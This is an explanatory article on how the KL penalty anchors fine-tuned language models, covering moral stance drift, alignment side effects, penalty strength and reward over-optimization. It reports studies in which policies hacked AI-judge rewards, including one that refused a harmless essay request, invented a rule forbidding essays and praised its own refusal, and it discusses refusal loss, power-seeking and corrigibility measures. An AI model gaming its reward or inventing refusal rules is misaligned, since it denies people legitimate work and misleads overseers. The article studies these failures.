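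The researchers attribute SimPO's limited drift to its margin, because the training signal fades once the preferred response is far enough ahead. But when they tried a wide range of margins, the drift stayed about the same. They take this as a sign that the structure of the method limits the drift. The result could equally count against their explanation, because if the margin were what stopped the training, a larger one should have allowed more drift.

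Another possible explanation for why DPO moved the furthest is its learning rate, which sets the size of each update. The researchers followed recommended settings for each method, so they trained DPO at 20 times the rate of PPO and SimPO. Without a comparison at matched rates, it is impossible to tell how much of DPO's drift came from its objective.

PPO also differs from DPO in that it reinforces only answers the model itself produces, while DPO trains on finished answers from both sides. After training on WildChat, the Llama model tended to open a reply on abortion by stating that it had no personal opinions. If it seldom argues against abortion, PPO can seldom reward it for doing so, as with the selfish model in the prisoner's dilemma.

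The runs that began from Alpaca suggest that PPO's effect depends on the starting model. Alpaca had taught these models to take sides. When training favored opposition, PPO raised opposition by 0.37 on immigration and 0.54 on progressive economic policy, compared with 0.26 and 0.31 for DPO. These numbers may be unreliable, because the paper reports identical drifts for the Llama and Qwen models on every topic, probably through a copying error. If they are right for even one model, "PPO preserves the values from SFT" is too general a conclusion. The KL penalty could still partly explain the difference between starting models, since an opposing answer incurs a smaller penalty when the reference policy sometimes gives one.

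The best evidence for the anchor comes from varying the KL coefficient, β. Bhatia and colleagues did this for the WildChat-trained Llama model and tracked its support on abortion, immigration and climate change. With a large β the stances stayed near the reference's, and with a smaller β they drifted more. The method and starting model stayed the same while the penalty changed, so the result supports a causal claim that the comparison between methods does not, namely that a strong enough penalty holds stances in place. How much of PPO's stability at the main setting, β = 0.05, came from the penalty remains uncertain.

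For DPO, Bhatia and colleagues state the opposite relation, that smaller values of β "increase adherence" to the reference and larger values permit more drift. This contradicts both their account of PPO and the formula for the ideal solution. The sentence is probably a slip, although they cite a second sweep on the same three topics as confirmation. One possible cause of the reversed pattern is that the DPO gradient is proportional to β at the start of training, so a small β could slow a short run. But Adam, the optimizer they name for SFT and PPO, rescales its updates and would largely cancel that effect. Either way, a developer who lowered β in DPO to hold moral verdicts more tightly would be relying on an accident of training, contrary to what the objective implies.

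### What a stance leaves out

A stance is only the side an answer takes, not the reasons for it. After SimPO training, one Qwen model rejected closing the gates to immigrants, then recommended stricter screening so that only people who are "wanted and needed" could enter. That answer and one that appealed to the rights of refugees would probably both count as support for immigration. If training replaced the second kind of answer with the first, the measured drift would be close to zero.

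The neutral category is just as broad, covering careful weighing of both sides, refusals to answer and stock disclaimers. The large drift toward neutral after training on WildChat may therefore reflect a habit of declining to give opinions more than any change in how the model would judge.

The topic labels can also make the measured stances misleading. For family values, the researchers' "oppose" responses defended traditional families, but the classifier measured whether an answer supported "family and relationship values". DPO training that preferred those responses therefore raised measured support, by 0.18 in the Llama model and 0.21 in the Qwen model. Something similar probably happened with racism, where training on anti-racist answers raised measured support for "racism" by 0.18 and 0.17. The classifier may count an answer that treats racism as a serious problem as support for the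 topic.

Averaging can hide inconsistency between cases. A model whose answers support admitting foreign doctors but oppose admitting refugees can have the same average stance as one whose answers are lukewarm about both. If training made half the answers on a topic more supportive and the other half less supportive by the same amount, the drift would be zero even though every answer had changed. PPO's drift of 0.00 on immigration therefore does not establish that individual judgments stayed the same.

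The test also captures little about unusual questions. The researchers built it from topics that many people had raised, and each topic's score averages 50 questions. If a model switched from certain support to certain opposition on one question, its support for the topic would fall by 0.02, the same amount that support for immigration changed when PPO training favoured opposition.

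## Raising the penalty: a 2026 test on fifteen alignment measures

Bhatia and colleagues trained models on answers that took sides. Most fine-tuning has a more ordinary purpose, such as better mathematics, and any change in a model's conduct is a side effect. Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, measured such side effects and tested whether a stronger KL penalty reduces them. They fine-tuned four models on mathematics or programming problems. The models, two Qwen and two Llama, had 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and had already gone through alignment training. The fine-tuning had no moral content, and none of the tests asked whether an act was wrong. The study therefore shows how an anchor affects unintended changes, and it bears on moral verdicts only by analogy.

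The fifteen measures include refusal of harmful requests, truthfulness, bias and sycophancy (agreeing with users against the evidence). Six others concern human control over AI, such as power-seeking and corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown). For those six, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to two written options, so "power-seeking" here means favouring one of those options over the other.

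SFT with no penalty moved the measures by 4.96 percentage points on average across the four models. The changes ranged from a fall of 26 points to a rise of 18, and the largest were in safety and control.

### Three penalty strengths

Elcock and colleagues then added a KL penalty to SFT for two of the models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B. SFT has no reward, so β sets the balance between staying close to the reference and imitating the example solutions. The reference was the frozen starting model. The penalty compared the trained model's probabilities for every possible next token with the reference's, but only on the mathematics and programming text used for training, which included no harmful requests or questions about shutdown.

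With two models, two tasks and every sub-measure counted separately, there were 112 comparisons with the starting models:

| β | Mean absolute drift (points) | Shifted | Equivalent | Indeterminate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plain SFT) | 4.68 | 32 | 33 | 47 |
| 0.05 | 4.26 | 33 | 30 | 49 |
| 0.10 | 3.80 | 27 | 35 | 50 |
| 0.50 | 2.29 | 13 | 46 | 53 |

The weakest penalty had very little effect, while the strongest halved the average drift. A toy calculation suggests why. Suppose the reference gives the next token of an example solution a probability of 0.5, and training continues until the loss on that token is as low as possible. In this idealized case, a β of 0.05 or 0.10 hardly restrains imitation, and the probability still rises above 0.999. With β = 0.50, it stops at about 0.90.

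A penalty on mathematics text probably protects refusals through the parameters that all prompts share. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, found that a model's divergence from the original model on a new task predicts how much performance it loses on old ones. In their experiments with language models, this divergence accounted for 71 percent of the variation in forgetting. Their old tasks mostly tested knowledge and skill, and the relationship may be weaker for conduct such as refusals.

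The sweep used only one training run per setting, and results can vary a lot by chance between runs. Cao, Lyu and colleagues (2026) repeated fine-tunes with three random seeds in *Harmfulness Remains Linearly Decodable While Refusal Behavior Degrades under Benign Fine-Tuning*, and compliance with harmful requests typically differed by 5 points between seeds and in one case by 26. Averaging over 112 comparisons helps, but the step from 4.68 to 4.26 could easily be noise, though the step to 2.29 is harder to attribute to chance.

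The two models in the sweep also seem to have been the steadier of the four, since plain SFT moved sub-measures by an average of 8.76 points across all four. Elcock and colleagues do not compare the drift at each β with the model's gains in mathematics or programming. A penalty that reduced side effects only by preventing the model from learning would be of little use, and the drift figures alone cannot rule that out.

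### What "shifted" means

Elcock and colleagues used two one-sided tests (TOST), which require evidence that a measure stayed stable. They set a margin of 5 percentage points and counted a measure as equivalent only if the data ruled out both a fall and a rise larger than that. An ordinary significance test checks for evidence of a change, and if the test is small, it may miss a real change that readers then mistake for stability.

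Suppose a model's refusal rate falls by 1 point. If the plausible range for the true change runs from a fall of 4 points to a rise of 2, the rate counts as equivalent. If the range runs from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 6, the result is indeterminate. The paper defines equivalence but not "shifted", which presumably means that the whole range lies beyond the margin.

The number of indeterminate results stayed near 50 at every β, probably because several of the tests are too small to show equivalence within a 5-point margin. The refusal test has 400 requests. If a model refuses about half of them, and the analysis treats the two models' answers as independent samples, the uncertainty on the change is about 7 points either way, so a model whose refusal rate had not changed at all would still not count as equivalent.

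The fall from 32 shifted measures to 13 is good evidence that a strong penalty prevents large changes, but it does not show that the other 99 stayed the same. At β = 0.50, only 46 of the 112 passed as equivalent. Even those may have changed, since a model that refused 3 percent fewer harmful requests would pass on a large enough test.

### Good and bad changes alike

Plain SFT improved 28 measures, worsened 30 and left two unchanged. Elcock and colleagues observe that the penalty pulls a model back towards its baseline on improved and worsened measures alike, so raising β also removes some of the improvements. This happens because the objective contains the reference model's probabilities but no term for whether a departure from them is good.

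Mean absolute drift is therefore a measure of resemblance to the starting model. A developer who sees it fall from 4.68 to 2.29 knows that the model has changed less, but not whether it is safer than it would have been. (If the starting model's moral judgments are wrong, the same pull preserves the errors.)

The researchers also had to judge which changes were improvements. They describe corrigibility as accepting correction, modification or shutdown by authorized operators, but their scoring table marks a lower rate of accepting modification as better. This is probably a slip, and it would not affect the size of the drift, but it could make a loss of corrigibility look like a gain.

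### Did the penalty steady the reinforcement learning runs?

All four models were also trained on the same problems with a reinforcement learning method called GRPO (group relative policy optimization). In GRPO, the model writes 16 solutions to each problem, a program scores them, and training favours those that score above the group's average. The mean shift was 1.53 points, compared with 4.96 for plain SFT. Of 60 comparisons, 47 were equivalent and three had shifted, all in the largest Llama model. The 1.53 is not comparable with the 2.29 from the sweep, because the 2.29 covers fewer models and counts each sub-measure and task separately.

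These runs used a KL penalty toward the frozen starting model, with β = 0.005. Elcock and colleagues report no reinforcement learning runs without this penalty, so their results cannot show how much of the stability it caused.

Other experiments suggest that the penalty had rather little effect. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, ran GRPO with β = 0.05 and with no penalty, then tested the models on skills outside the training task, including safety. The two versions showed similarly small losses, except when Llama models were trained to follow instructions. Shenfeld and colleagues used no explicit penalty in their reinforcement learning and still found almost no loss on earlier tasks.

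Both groups credit on-policy training, in which the model learns from its own responses, as in PPO. SFT instead pulls the model towards text from other sources. If the groups are right, reinforcement learning already tends to keep the model near its starting policy, and a small KL penalty adds only a little to that tendency.

That stability may not carry over to training on a moral reward. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that under the optimal policy for a KL-penalized objective, the proportion of safe responses changes by the covariance between safety and the weight exp(r/β), divided by the average weight. If correct and incorrect solutions are equally likely to be safe, the covariance is zero and the proportion stays the same.

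This holds at any penalty strength, as it does for Bhatia and colleagues' ordinary preference data. The condition is plausible for a reward based on checking algebra, but a moral reward violates it by design because it scores some verdicts higher than others.

Even rewards for reasoning do not guarantee stability. Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, compared released reasoning models with ordinary chat models. On short moral scenarios from ETHICS, the models trained with GRPO-style methods judged 53.3 percent correctly, compared with 59.1 percent for the chat models, and declined to judge 15.8 percent of the time, compared with 0.5 percent. They also gave stereotyped answers to 14.4 percent of neutral prompts, compared with 4.9 percent. Reinforcement learning may not be the only cause, since one of these models, DeepScaleR, had first gone through distillation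 (training on a stronger model's outputs). Still, Elcock and colleagues' runs do not establish that reinforcement learning preserves alignment in general.

### Inside the models

Elcock and colleagues also examined activations, the numbers a network computes at each layer as it processes text. They wanted to know whether changes in behavior came with changes in how the models represented seven concepts, including refusal, sycophancy and power-seeking.

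For refusal, the researchers followed the method of *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). They gave a model a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, recorded its activations at the last token before the answer began, averaged them within each set, and subtracted one average from the other. The result is a vector whose direction shows how the two sets differ and whose length shows how far apart they are. For the other concepts, they contrasted opposite continuations, such as a sycophantic reply and a non-sycophantic one.

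The researchers measured each arrow's length after fine-tuning as a fraction of its length before, at the layer where the two sets were easiest to separate. SFT shortened several arrows, but reinforcement learning mostly did not. The penalty partly reversed the shortening. In Qwen2.5-3B after mathematics training, the fraction for refusal was 0.87 at β = 0.05 and 0.92 at the higher settings.

Across checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training), the change in an arrow's length correlated with the change in the matching behaviour. Ignoring the sign, the correlation was 0.57 for coordination with other AI systems, 0.81 for refusal and 0.95 for power-seeking. The two changes therefore share about a third of their variation for coordination and about 90 percent for power-seeking.

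These correlations are weaker evidence than they look, because checkpoints from one run resemble each other and so provide fewer independent cases than points. Heavier training could also change both activations and behaviour without one explaining the other. Cao and colleagues ran a control for this, using a fixed test for the length of a request, which is unrelated to harm. Where fine-tuning had weakened refusals, this test kept only 58 percent of its original separation at the last token before the answer. Some loss at that position is evidently a general effect of fine-tuning, although the loss for harmfulness was greater and followed refusals much more closely.

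The correlation is also hard to interpret because it was positive for refusal but negative for power-seeking and sycophancy. Elcock and colleagues suggest that the behavioural scores may run in opposite directions, which might explain the difference. They also suggest that some arrows may represent the absence of a behaviour, but reversing an arrow doesn't change its length, so that cannot explain a negative correlation with length. For now, a developer who saw an arrow shrink could not tell from that alone whether the model's behaviour had improved.

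Length also doesn't measure rotation, so an arrow could point in a quite different direction and still score 1.0. *Anchoring Refusal Direction* (2025) reports that the refusal arrow turns steadily during instruction tuning, especially early on.

### Outputs and values

In some SFT runs, behaviours such as sycophancy first moved away from the baseline and later partly returned, while the overall distance between the fine-tuned model's activations and the original model's kept growing. The model was returning to its old answers through different internal computations. A KL penalty cannot detect this because it compares only outputs.

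The evidence doesn't show that the model's values had drifted in ways its outputs didn't reveal. Activations can change a lot without harm. In a small image-classification experiment, Shenfeld and colleagues found that the size of this change accounted for only about half of the variation in forgetting, while output divergence accounted for 96 percent. Values also seem to be dispositions to judge and act, so a model that gave the same outputs as before on every possible prompt would have the same values. But nobody tests every prompt, so internal change matters mainly as a reason to suspect that the model will answer differently on untested ones.

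Cao and colleagues show that the opposite mismatch can also occur, in which a model's behavior changes but its internal distinction between harmful and harmless requests remains intact. They fine-tuned eight chat models on harmless data to produce 138 versions. In 84 of these, the rate of compliance with harmful requests rose by at least 10 percentage points. They then tested the versions with a probe, a simple classifier fitted to the original model's activations, without refitting it. At the last token of the request, the probe separated harmful from harmless requests in all 138 versions as well as it had in the original models. At the last token before the answer, it kept a median of only 38 percent of its original separation in the versions with weakened refusals.

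Elcock and colleagues took their readings at that second position, so the shorter refusal arrow they found may reflect a weaker tendency to refuse rather than a weaker ability to recognize harm. But a probe shows only that information is present, not that the model uses it. A model that can still tell harmful requests from harmless ones but helps with both has not kept a value in the sense most people mean.

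An internal component that affects moral verdicts may not be specifically moral. In *Disambiguating Moral Circuits and Moral Features in Language Models*, the parts of the network that changed moral answers contributed about as much to judgments of manners, prudence and taste. Features that seemed to mark moral content responded mostly to the word "morally" in the prompt. A developer who anchored such a feature along with the outputs might be protecting the model's response to that word.

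## Choosing the penalty's strength when the moral reward is flawed

Elcock and colleagues judged each penalty strength by how far it let a model drift. That test doesn't suit a developer who trains on a moral reward, because the training is meant to change some of the model's verdicts. A weak penalty lets the model learn what the reward gets wrong as well as what it gets right, and a strong one blocks both. The best strength depends on how wrong the reward is, which the developer usually doesn't know.

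### Ways of setting the strength

The simplest way to choose β, the penalty's strength, is a sweep, in which researchers train several models with different fixed values of β and keep the one that does best on a separate test. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports a sweep for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained on human feedback. People rated the answers poorly both without a KL penalty and with β = 2, and the best values lay in between.

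A fixed β doesn't determine how far the model moves from the reference policy. Ziegler and colleagues found that runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different KL divergences. For some experiments they therefore used a controller that adjusts β to keep the KL near a target, as Tennant and colleagues later did. At each update, the controller computes (KL − target)/target, clips the result to between −0.2 and 0.2, and multiplies β by 1 plus a tenth of the clipped value. β can change by at most 2 percent per update, so doubling it takes at least 35 updates.

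If a moral reward provides little incentive to change the model, the divergence stays below the target and β keeps falling, which pushes the model to change anyway. A target divergence is therefore a poor choice for a developer who would be happy with no change.

A KL budget sets only an upper limit on the policy's total divergence from the reference policy. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) points out that the KL penalty is the Lagrangian form of such a limit, so for a suitable β the same policy solves both the penalized and the budgeted problem. A developer who sets a budget knows the largest possible divergence but not the matching β, which is the amount of reward the penalty subtracts per nat.

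Early stopping needs no penalty, because the developer tracks the divergence, or the score on a separate test, and ends training at a chosen point. Methods can also be combined. In *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* (2024), a study of writing style, the researchers used a controller and also discarded any run that ended with a divergence above 20, because they associated larger values with repetitive reward hacking. β can also follow a schedule. In *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback and Verifiable Rewards* (2026), cutting β to a half, then a third, and so on worked notably better than a fixed β, though not as well as periodically replacing the reference.

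Recent developers often use a weak penalty, or none, where a program can check the answers. *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* (2025) dropped the penalty for questions with known answers but kept it for open-ended questions to prevent reward hacking. Lambert, in *Regularization in RL, Why RL Generalizes, and Why SFT Forgets*, lists several 2026 recipes for training agents without the penalty, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3. He adds that rewards a program can verify are much less prone to over-optimization than reward models. No program can verify a moral verdict, so these recipes are little evidence that a moral reward needs no anchor.

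| Year | Source | Type of training | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues | Summaries | 0.1 and 0.03 |
| 2022 | *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* | Following instructions | Best around 0.01 to 0.02 |
| 2024 | *Dynamic Multi-Reward Weighting for Multi-Style Controllable Generation* | Writing style | 0.2 to 0.4 at the start, then adaptive |
| 2025 | *Improving Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Systems with Group Similarity Rewards* | Answering questions | 0 with known answers, 0.05 without |
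| 2026 | Lambert, on the open-instruct software | General | 0.05 |

These values are hard to compare because each depends on the scale of its reward. Suppose an AI judge scores answers from 0 to 9 and gives one verdict one point more than another. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of giving the higher-scored verdict over the other by about 22,000. If the developer divides all the scores by 9 and leaves β alone, that factor drops to about 3.

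For each prompt, GRPO subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. A group of answers that score 8.0 or 8.1 therefore produces the same training signal as a group that score 2 or 9 in the same proportions. As a result, the reward counts as much against the KL penalty on moral questions where the judge scores the answers almost equally as on those where its scores differ widely.

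### The rise and fall of the true reward

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens to the true reward when training maximizes a flawed one. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained policies on a proxy's scores with PPO and checked the results against the gold model. Researchers still copy this design, though the models are small and old by now.

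The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, the researchers fitted the gold score with

R(d) = d · (a − b · log d).

(They call the two constants α and β, but this β is not the penalty strength.) Larger proxies had a smaller b, while a stayed nearly the same.

The gold score peaks where its slope is zero, at d = exp(a/b − 1). With the made-up values a = 1 and b = 0.5, the peak is at d = 2.7, a KL divergence of 7.4 nats, and the gold score there is 1.36 standard deviations above its starting point. By 55 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. If b were 0.4, the peak would be at 20 nats. A developer who estimated b as 0.4 when it was really 0.5 would therefore aim for almost three times the right divergence and get a gain of 1.12 standard deviations instead of 1.36.

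Gao and colleagues varied the KL penalty and found that the gold score depended only on the divergence a policy had reached. An unpenalized run stopped at the same divergence scored just as well, so they compare the penalty to early stopping and left it out of their other experiments. They warn that this result may depend on the training settings. Lambert states the opposite in *Over Optimization*, that a higher penalty reduces over-optimization at a given divergence, but he cites no experiment. Even if the average gold scores match, the two methods may produce models with different moral verdicts, since models at equal divergence can behave very differently.

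The same curve appears without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that it fits DPO and related methods well, with GPT-4's preferences used as the gold score. A developer who switches to DPO therefore still has the problem of choosing β.

A strong penalty isn't automatically the cautious choice either. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) tested β values from 0.1 down to 0.002 in a version of DPO that trains on answers the model generates during training. As β fell, the peak gold rating rose from 357 to 1,122 Elo, and the divergence at the peak rose from 0.06 to 0.89. The paper doesn't claim to have found a safe limit, but in this setting a developer who chose β = 0.1 for safety would have given up most of the real improvement.

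The right budget also depends on how much data the reward model has learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove for a simplified model that the gain in true reward is at most

σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } ).

Here K is the KL budget, M is the number of comparisons, σ is the spread of true rewards, and p is the share of all possible responses that suit a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, more divergence cannot raise this ceiling. The budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of M, so collecting ten times as many comparisons should increase it by only about 2.3 nats.

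Aouad and colleagues varied M from 600 to 300,000, with a 70-billion-parameter gold model supplying the labels. The best gold score closely followed the predicted square root of log M, even when random noise changed a third of the labels. Moral feedback is likely to have systematic errors. If a judge consistently excuses deception, its mistakes don't average out, and collecting more of its labels would seem, under this rule, to justify moving even further in the wrong direction.

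### A KL penalty against an AI judge

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied the same design to AI judges in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. Their gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. They fine-tuned smaller Qwen3 models to reproduce its 0-to-9 scores, then used GRPO to train policies on the smaller judges' scores. The prompts were general instructions, so the results apply to moral training only by analogy.

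To test the penalty, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B against a Qwen3-14B judge that gives a score without reasoning first. They ran the training without a penalty and with β values of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1. At every setting, the policy hacked the reward in a similar way and scored badly with the gold judge by the end of training.

Liu and colleagues write that the policies reached high scores from the training judge when β was "larger than 0.01". This may have the direction reversed, because a smaller β restrains the policy less and would normally allow higher scores. If so, the stronger penalties held down the training score without improving the gold score. The finding that every policy hacked the reward holds either way.

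The training judge had looked reliable beforehand, agreeing with the gold judge on a fixed set of answers at about 88 on a scale where 100 is perfect. A developer who validates a moral judge on a fixed set of dilemmas could be misled in the same way, since training can lead the policy to answers unlike any in the set.

The sweep may not have gone high enough. Since GRPO measures rewards in standard deviations, even β = 0.1 is a weak anchor, and a value between 0.1 and 2 might have stopped the hacking, though it might also have stopped the learning. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports that raising β in a summarization sweep kept the policy closer to the reference but reduced exploration. The paper argues that the penalty controls how far a policy moves but not in which direction. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for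 Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* similarly argues that a policy confined to a smaller region is still trained to maximize the wrong reward. Both papers recommend changing how training uses the reward instead of relying on β.

That argument is right about moral verdicts but slightly understates the penalty's usefulness. Bizarre text that a judge happens to score highly is usually very unlikely under the reference, so producing it regularly takes a large divergence, while reversing a moral verdict may take only a couple of nats. The penalty is therefore better at preventing gibberish than plausible-sounding moral mistakes.

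### Large errors at a small divergence

A low divergence may not limit the damage, even in principle. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) consider a reward that is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, meaning that extreme values become rare more slowly than any exponential curve. They prove that some policies then earn an arbitrarily high average reward at a divergence arbitrarily close to zero. If the extreme rewards are errors, such a policy may be no better than the reference by the true standard.

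The proof uses a policy that gives more probability to a few responses with huge scores. Suppose the reference policy's scores are heavy-tailed, with a 1/t³ chance of exceeding t. The new policy gives responses scoring above t a total probability of 10/t, which adds about 10 or more to the average score, and otherwise behaves like the reference. The table compares this with a light-tailed reward, for which the chance of scoring above t is e^−t.

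| Score threshold, t | Share of responses above it | KL, heavy-tailed reward (nats) | KL, light-tailed reward (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 1.06 | 9.7 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 0.002 | 10.0 |

With the heavy-tailed reward, the exploit requires less KL divergence as it becomes rarer and more extreme. In the last row, only one response in 10,000 is exploitative, so the exploit would barely change the average divergence, and a person reading samples would probably miss it.

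The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues think that with a fixed β, the reward and the divergence are more likely to grow together, which could still bring real improvement. They worry more about a KL cap, or a controller that aims for a finite divergence. In those cases they expect training to make the exploits more extreme and ordinary responses worse, though they support this with an informal model, not an experiment.

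They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models and found little sign of them. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, though one was ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences with very high scores, but found only sequences with modest scores that were extremely unlikely under Llama 2-chat. Using the best of these 1 percent of the time would add 13 nats of divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They caution that a stronger search might find worse cases and that future rewards may have heavier tails.

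A bounded reward rules out this failure. If a judge's scores run from 0 to 9, Pinsker's inequality, which limits how far probabilities can shift at a given KL divergence, implies that 0.002 nats can raise the average score by at most about 0.3. But a bounded scale can distort moral judgment in another way. If the judge gives 0 to advice that would hurt one person's feelings, it can't score advice that would kill thousands any lower. Kwa and colleagues make a similar point about a stock-trading agent, which would ignore very large gains and losses if its developers clipped the reward.

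A moral reward can fail badly even without heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β improves the ideal policy's true quality without limit if quality and error are both light-tailed, error is independent of quality, and quality has no upper bound. They concede that independence doesn't seem to hold in practice. For example, a judge might be accurate about very good and very bad answers but erratic about middling ones. The highest scores may then go mostly to middling answers that the judge overrates, so selecting for ever higher scores stops improving quality. The judges in Liu and colleagues' experiment had bounded scores, which rules out heavy tails, and the policies still hacked them.

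### The missing moral gold standard

Gao and colleagues could see where the true reward peaked because they had chosen a model to define it, but nobody has such a model for right and wrong. People's ratings are the usual substitute, but they are also a proxy, and the researchers acknowledge that their experiment leaves out the gap between labels and what people intend. A sweep over β can show which setting a given group of raters prefers, but not at what point the model's moral judgment starts to get worse.

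Choosing β therefore means deciding how far to trust the reference over the moral reward, and a developer can make that decision explicit. Suppose the rewards have a variance of 1 and the reference gives a verdict with 99 percent probability, or log-odds of 4.6. In the ideal solution, the reward overturns the verdict if it favours the opposite answer by more than 4.6 × β. With β = 0.05, a gap of 0.23 standard deviations is enough. A developer who wants to require a gap of at least 2 standard deviations needs a β of about 0.43, well above most published values.

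In Bayesian terms, lowering β from 1 to 0.05 raises the reward's likelihood factor to the 20th power, as if 20 independent judges had given the same opinion. This gives far too much weight to a single AI judge that repeats its own bias.

Setting a very large β amounts to confidence in the reference's verdicts, so it is not a neutral choice. A single β also applies the same degree of trust to every subject, even though the reference may be reliable about cruelty to children and unreliable about the treatment of animals. To reflect that difference, the developer would have to set β separately for different kinds of questions.

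### Checks that could stand in for it

Held-out human verdicts are probably the best substitute. InstructGPT's developers chose β by human ratings rather than by the reward model's score, and a developer could do the same with moral cases. People who had no part in producing the reward would judge a set of acts, and the developer would choose the β or stopping point that gives the closest agreement with their verdicts.

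Raters can share the reward's faults. Ziegler and colleagues found that their raters preferred a model's summaries to human-written ones 96 percent of the time on one dataset, even though the model mostly copied whole sentences. The researchers suspect that many raters mainly checked for copying, a quick check that helps ensure accuracy. They call it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same people who trained it. In moral cases, raters might similarly reward a confident or caring tone. Asking them to judge the act before they see any model's answer would keep tone from influencing that judgment.

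Held-out verdicts are also noisy. With 400 cases and 80 percent agreement, the margin of error is about 4 points either way, so a small decline in moral judgment would be hard to detect. People disagree even about sentiment and summaries, where Ziegler and colleagues agreed with one another on the best of four texts only about 60 percent of the time. On contested moral questions, the developer would do better to compare the model's probabilities with the spread of people's verdicts than to look for a single right answer.

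Scoring the policy with a second reward model is an easier check. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment in which Bai and colleagues split a preference dataset in half, trained a reward model on each half, and used only one of the models to train the policy. After about 150,000 training samples, gains on that model stopped carrying over to the other. This check can reveal that a policy is exploiting the quirks of one reward model, but not that the whole dataset contains a moral mistake, because both models will have learned it.

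A stronger AI judge may not be safe either. When Liu and colleagues trained policies against small judges that reason before scoring, scores from the stronger gold judge rose too. But the researchers found that one policy had refused a harmless request for an essay about good habits, invented a rule that forbade writing essays, and praised its own refusal. It did the same kind of thing in all 100 examples they inspected. The gold judge accepted these refusals as correct even after the researchers added warnings about the trick to its prompt. They trained these policies without a KL penalty, so the result doesn't show whether one would have prevented this behavior.

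Reading a sample of answers takes little effort, and it caught what the gold judge missed. But it works best for strange behaviour, and a fluent argument for a mistaken verdict doesn't look strange. So a developer might also keep a set of cases on which almost everyone agrees, such as whether it is wrong to torture an animal for fun. If the verdicts on those cases begin to change, the penalty is too weak or training has gone on too long. The developer can learn little about harder cases from stable verdicts on these.

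## Repeated rounds: keeping the first reference or replacing it

A developer who repeatedly gathers moral feedback and fine-tunes the model on it has to choose a reference policy for each round. Descriptions of the KL penalty usually mention "the initial model", but after the first round that could mean the model before any moral training or the model at the start of the current round. Lambert notes in *Regularization* that the reference is most often a static instruction-tuned model but can also be an earlier checkpoint from reinforcement learning.

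Developers sometimes replace the first reference for convenience. *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Advantage-Induced Policy Alignment* (2023) describes an older method, advantage-weighted regression, whose ideal solution has the same exponential form as the KL-penalized one. In practice, the method replaces the first-round policy in that formula with the previous round's, so that it can train on answers the previous policy has just generated. This also changes how far a model's moral verdict can move over many rounds.

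### How the shifts add up

By the log-odds formula, each round moves a verdict away from its reference by the difference in reward divided by β. Suppose every round reaches its ideal solution. With a fixed reference, each round starts the calculation again from the first model:

log-odds after round n = first log-odds + (reward difference in round n) / β.

With a moving reference, each round starts from the result of the one before, so the shifts accumulate:

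log-odds after round n = first log-odds + (sum of the reward differences in rounds 1 to n) / β.

If the reward stays the same, running n rounds with penalty strength β and replacing the reference after each round gives the same result as running one round with penalty strength β/n.

Take the verdict on reading a partner's private messages, with "wrong" at 0.90, β = 0.5, and a reward that favours "permissible" by 0.5 in every round:

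| Round | "Wrong", fixed reference | "Wrong", moving reference | KL from the previous model, moving reference (nats) | KL from the first model, moving reference (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.073 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.77 | 0.55 | 0.115 | 0.41 |
| 3 | 0.77 | 0.31 | 0.117 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.77 | 0.14 | 0.076 | 1.58 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.06 | 0.037 | 1.96 |

Five rounds with a moving reference end at the same model as one round at β = 0.1. Each round adds at most 0.12 nats, and the five add up to 0.42, but the last model is 1.96 nats from the first. This is possible because KL divergence, unlike ordinary distance, can exceed the sum of the steps. The divergence per round shrinks after the third round because the probabilities change less as the new verdict approaches certainty, so a developer who watched only the per-round divergence would think training was settling down.

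The five penalties total 0.21 in reward, while the expected reward rises by 0.42. For the same reversal, the penalty measured from the first model would be 0.98, far more than the 0.42 gained.

A much smaller bias has the same effect if training goes on long enough. If each round favoured "permissible" by only 0.05, a fixed reference would keep the probability of "wrong" at 0.89, but with a moving reference that probability would fall below one half in the 22nd round.

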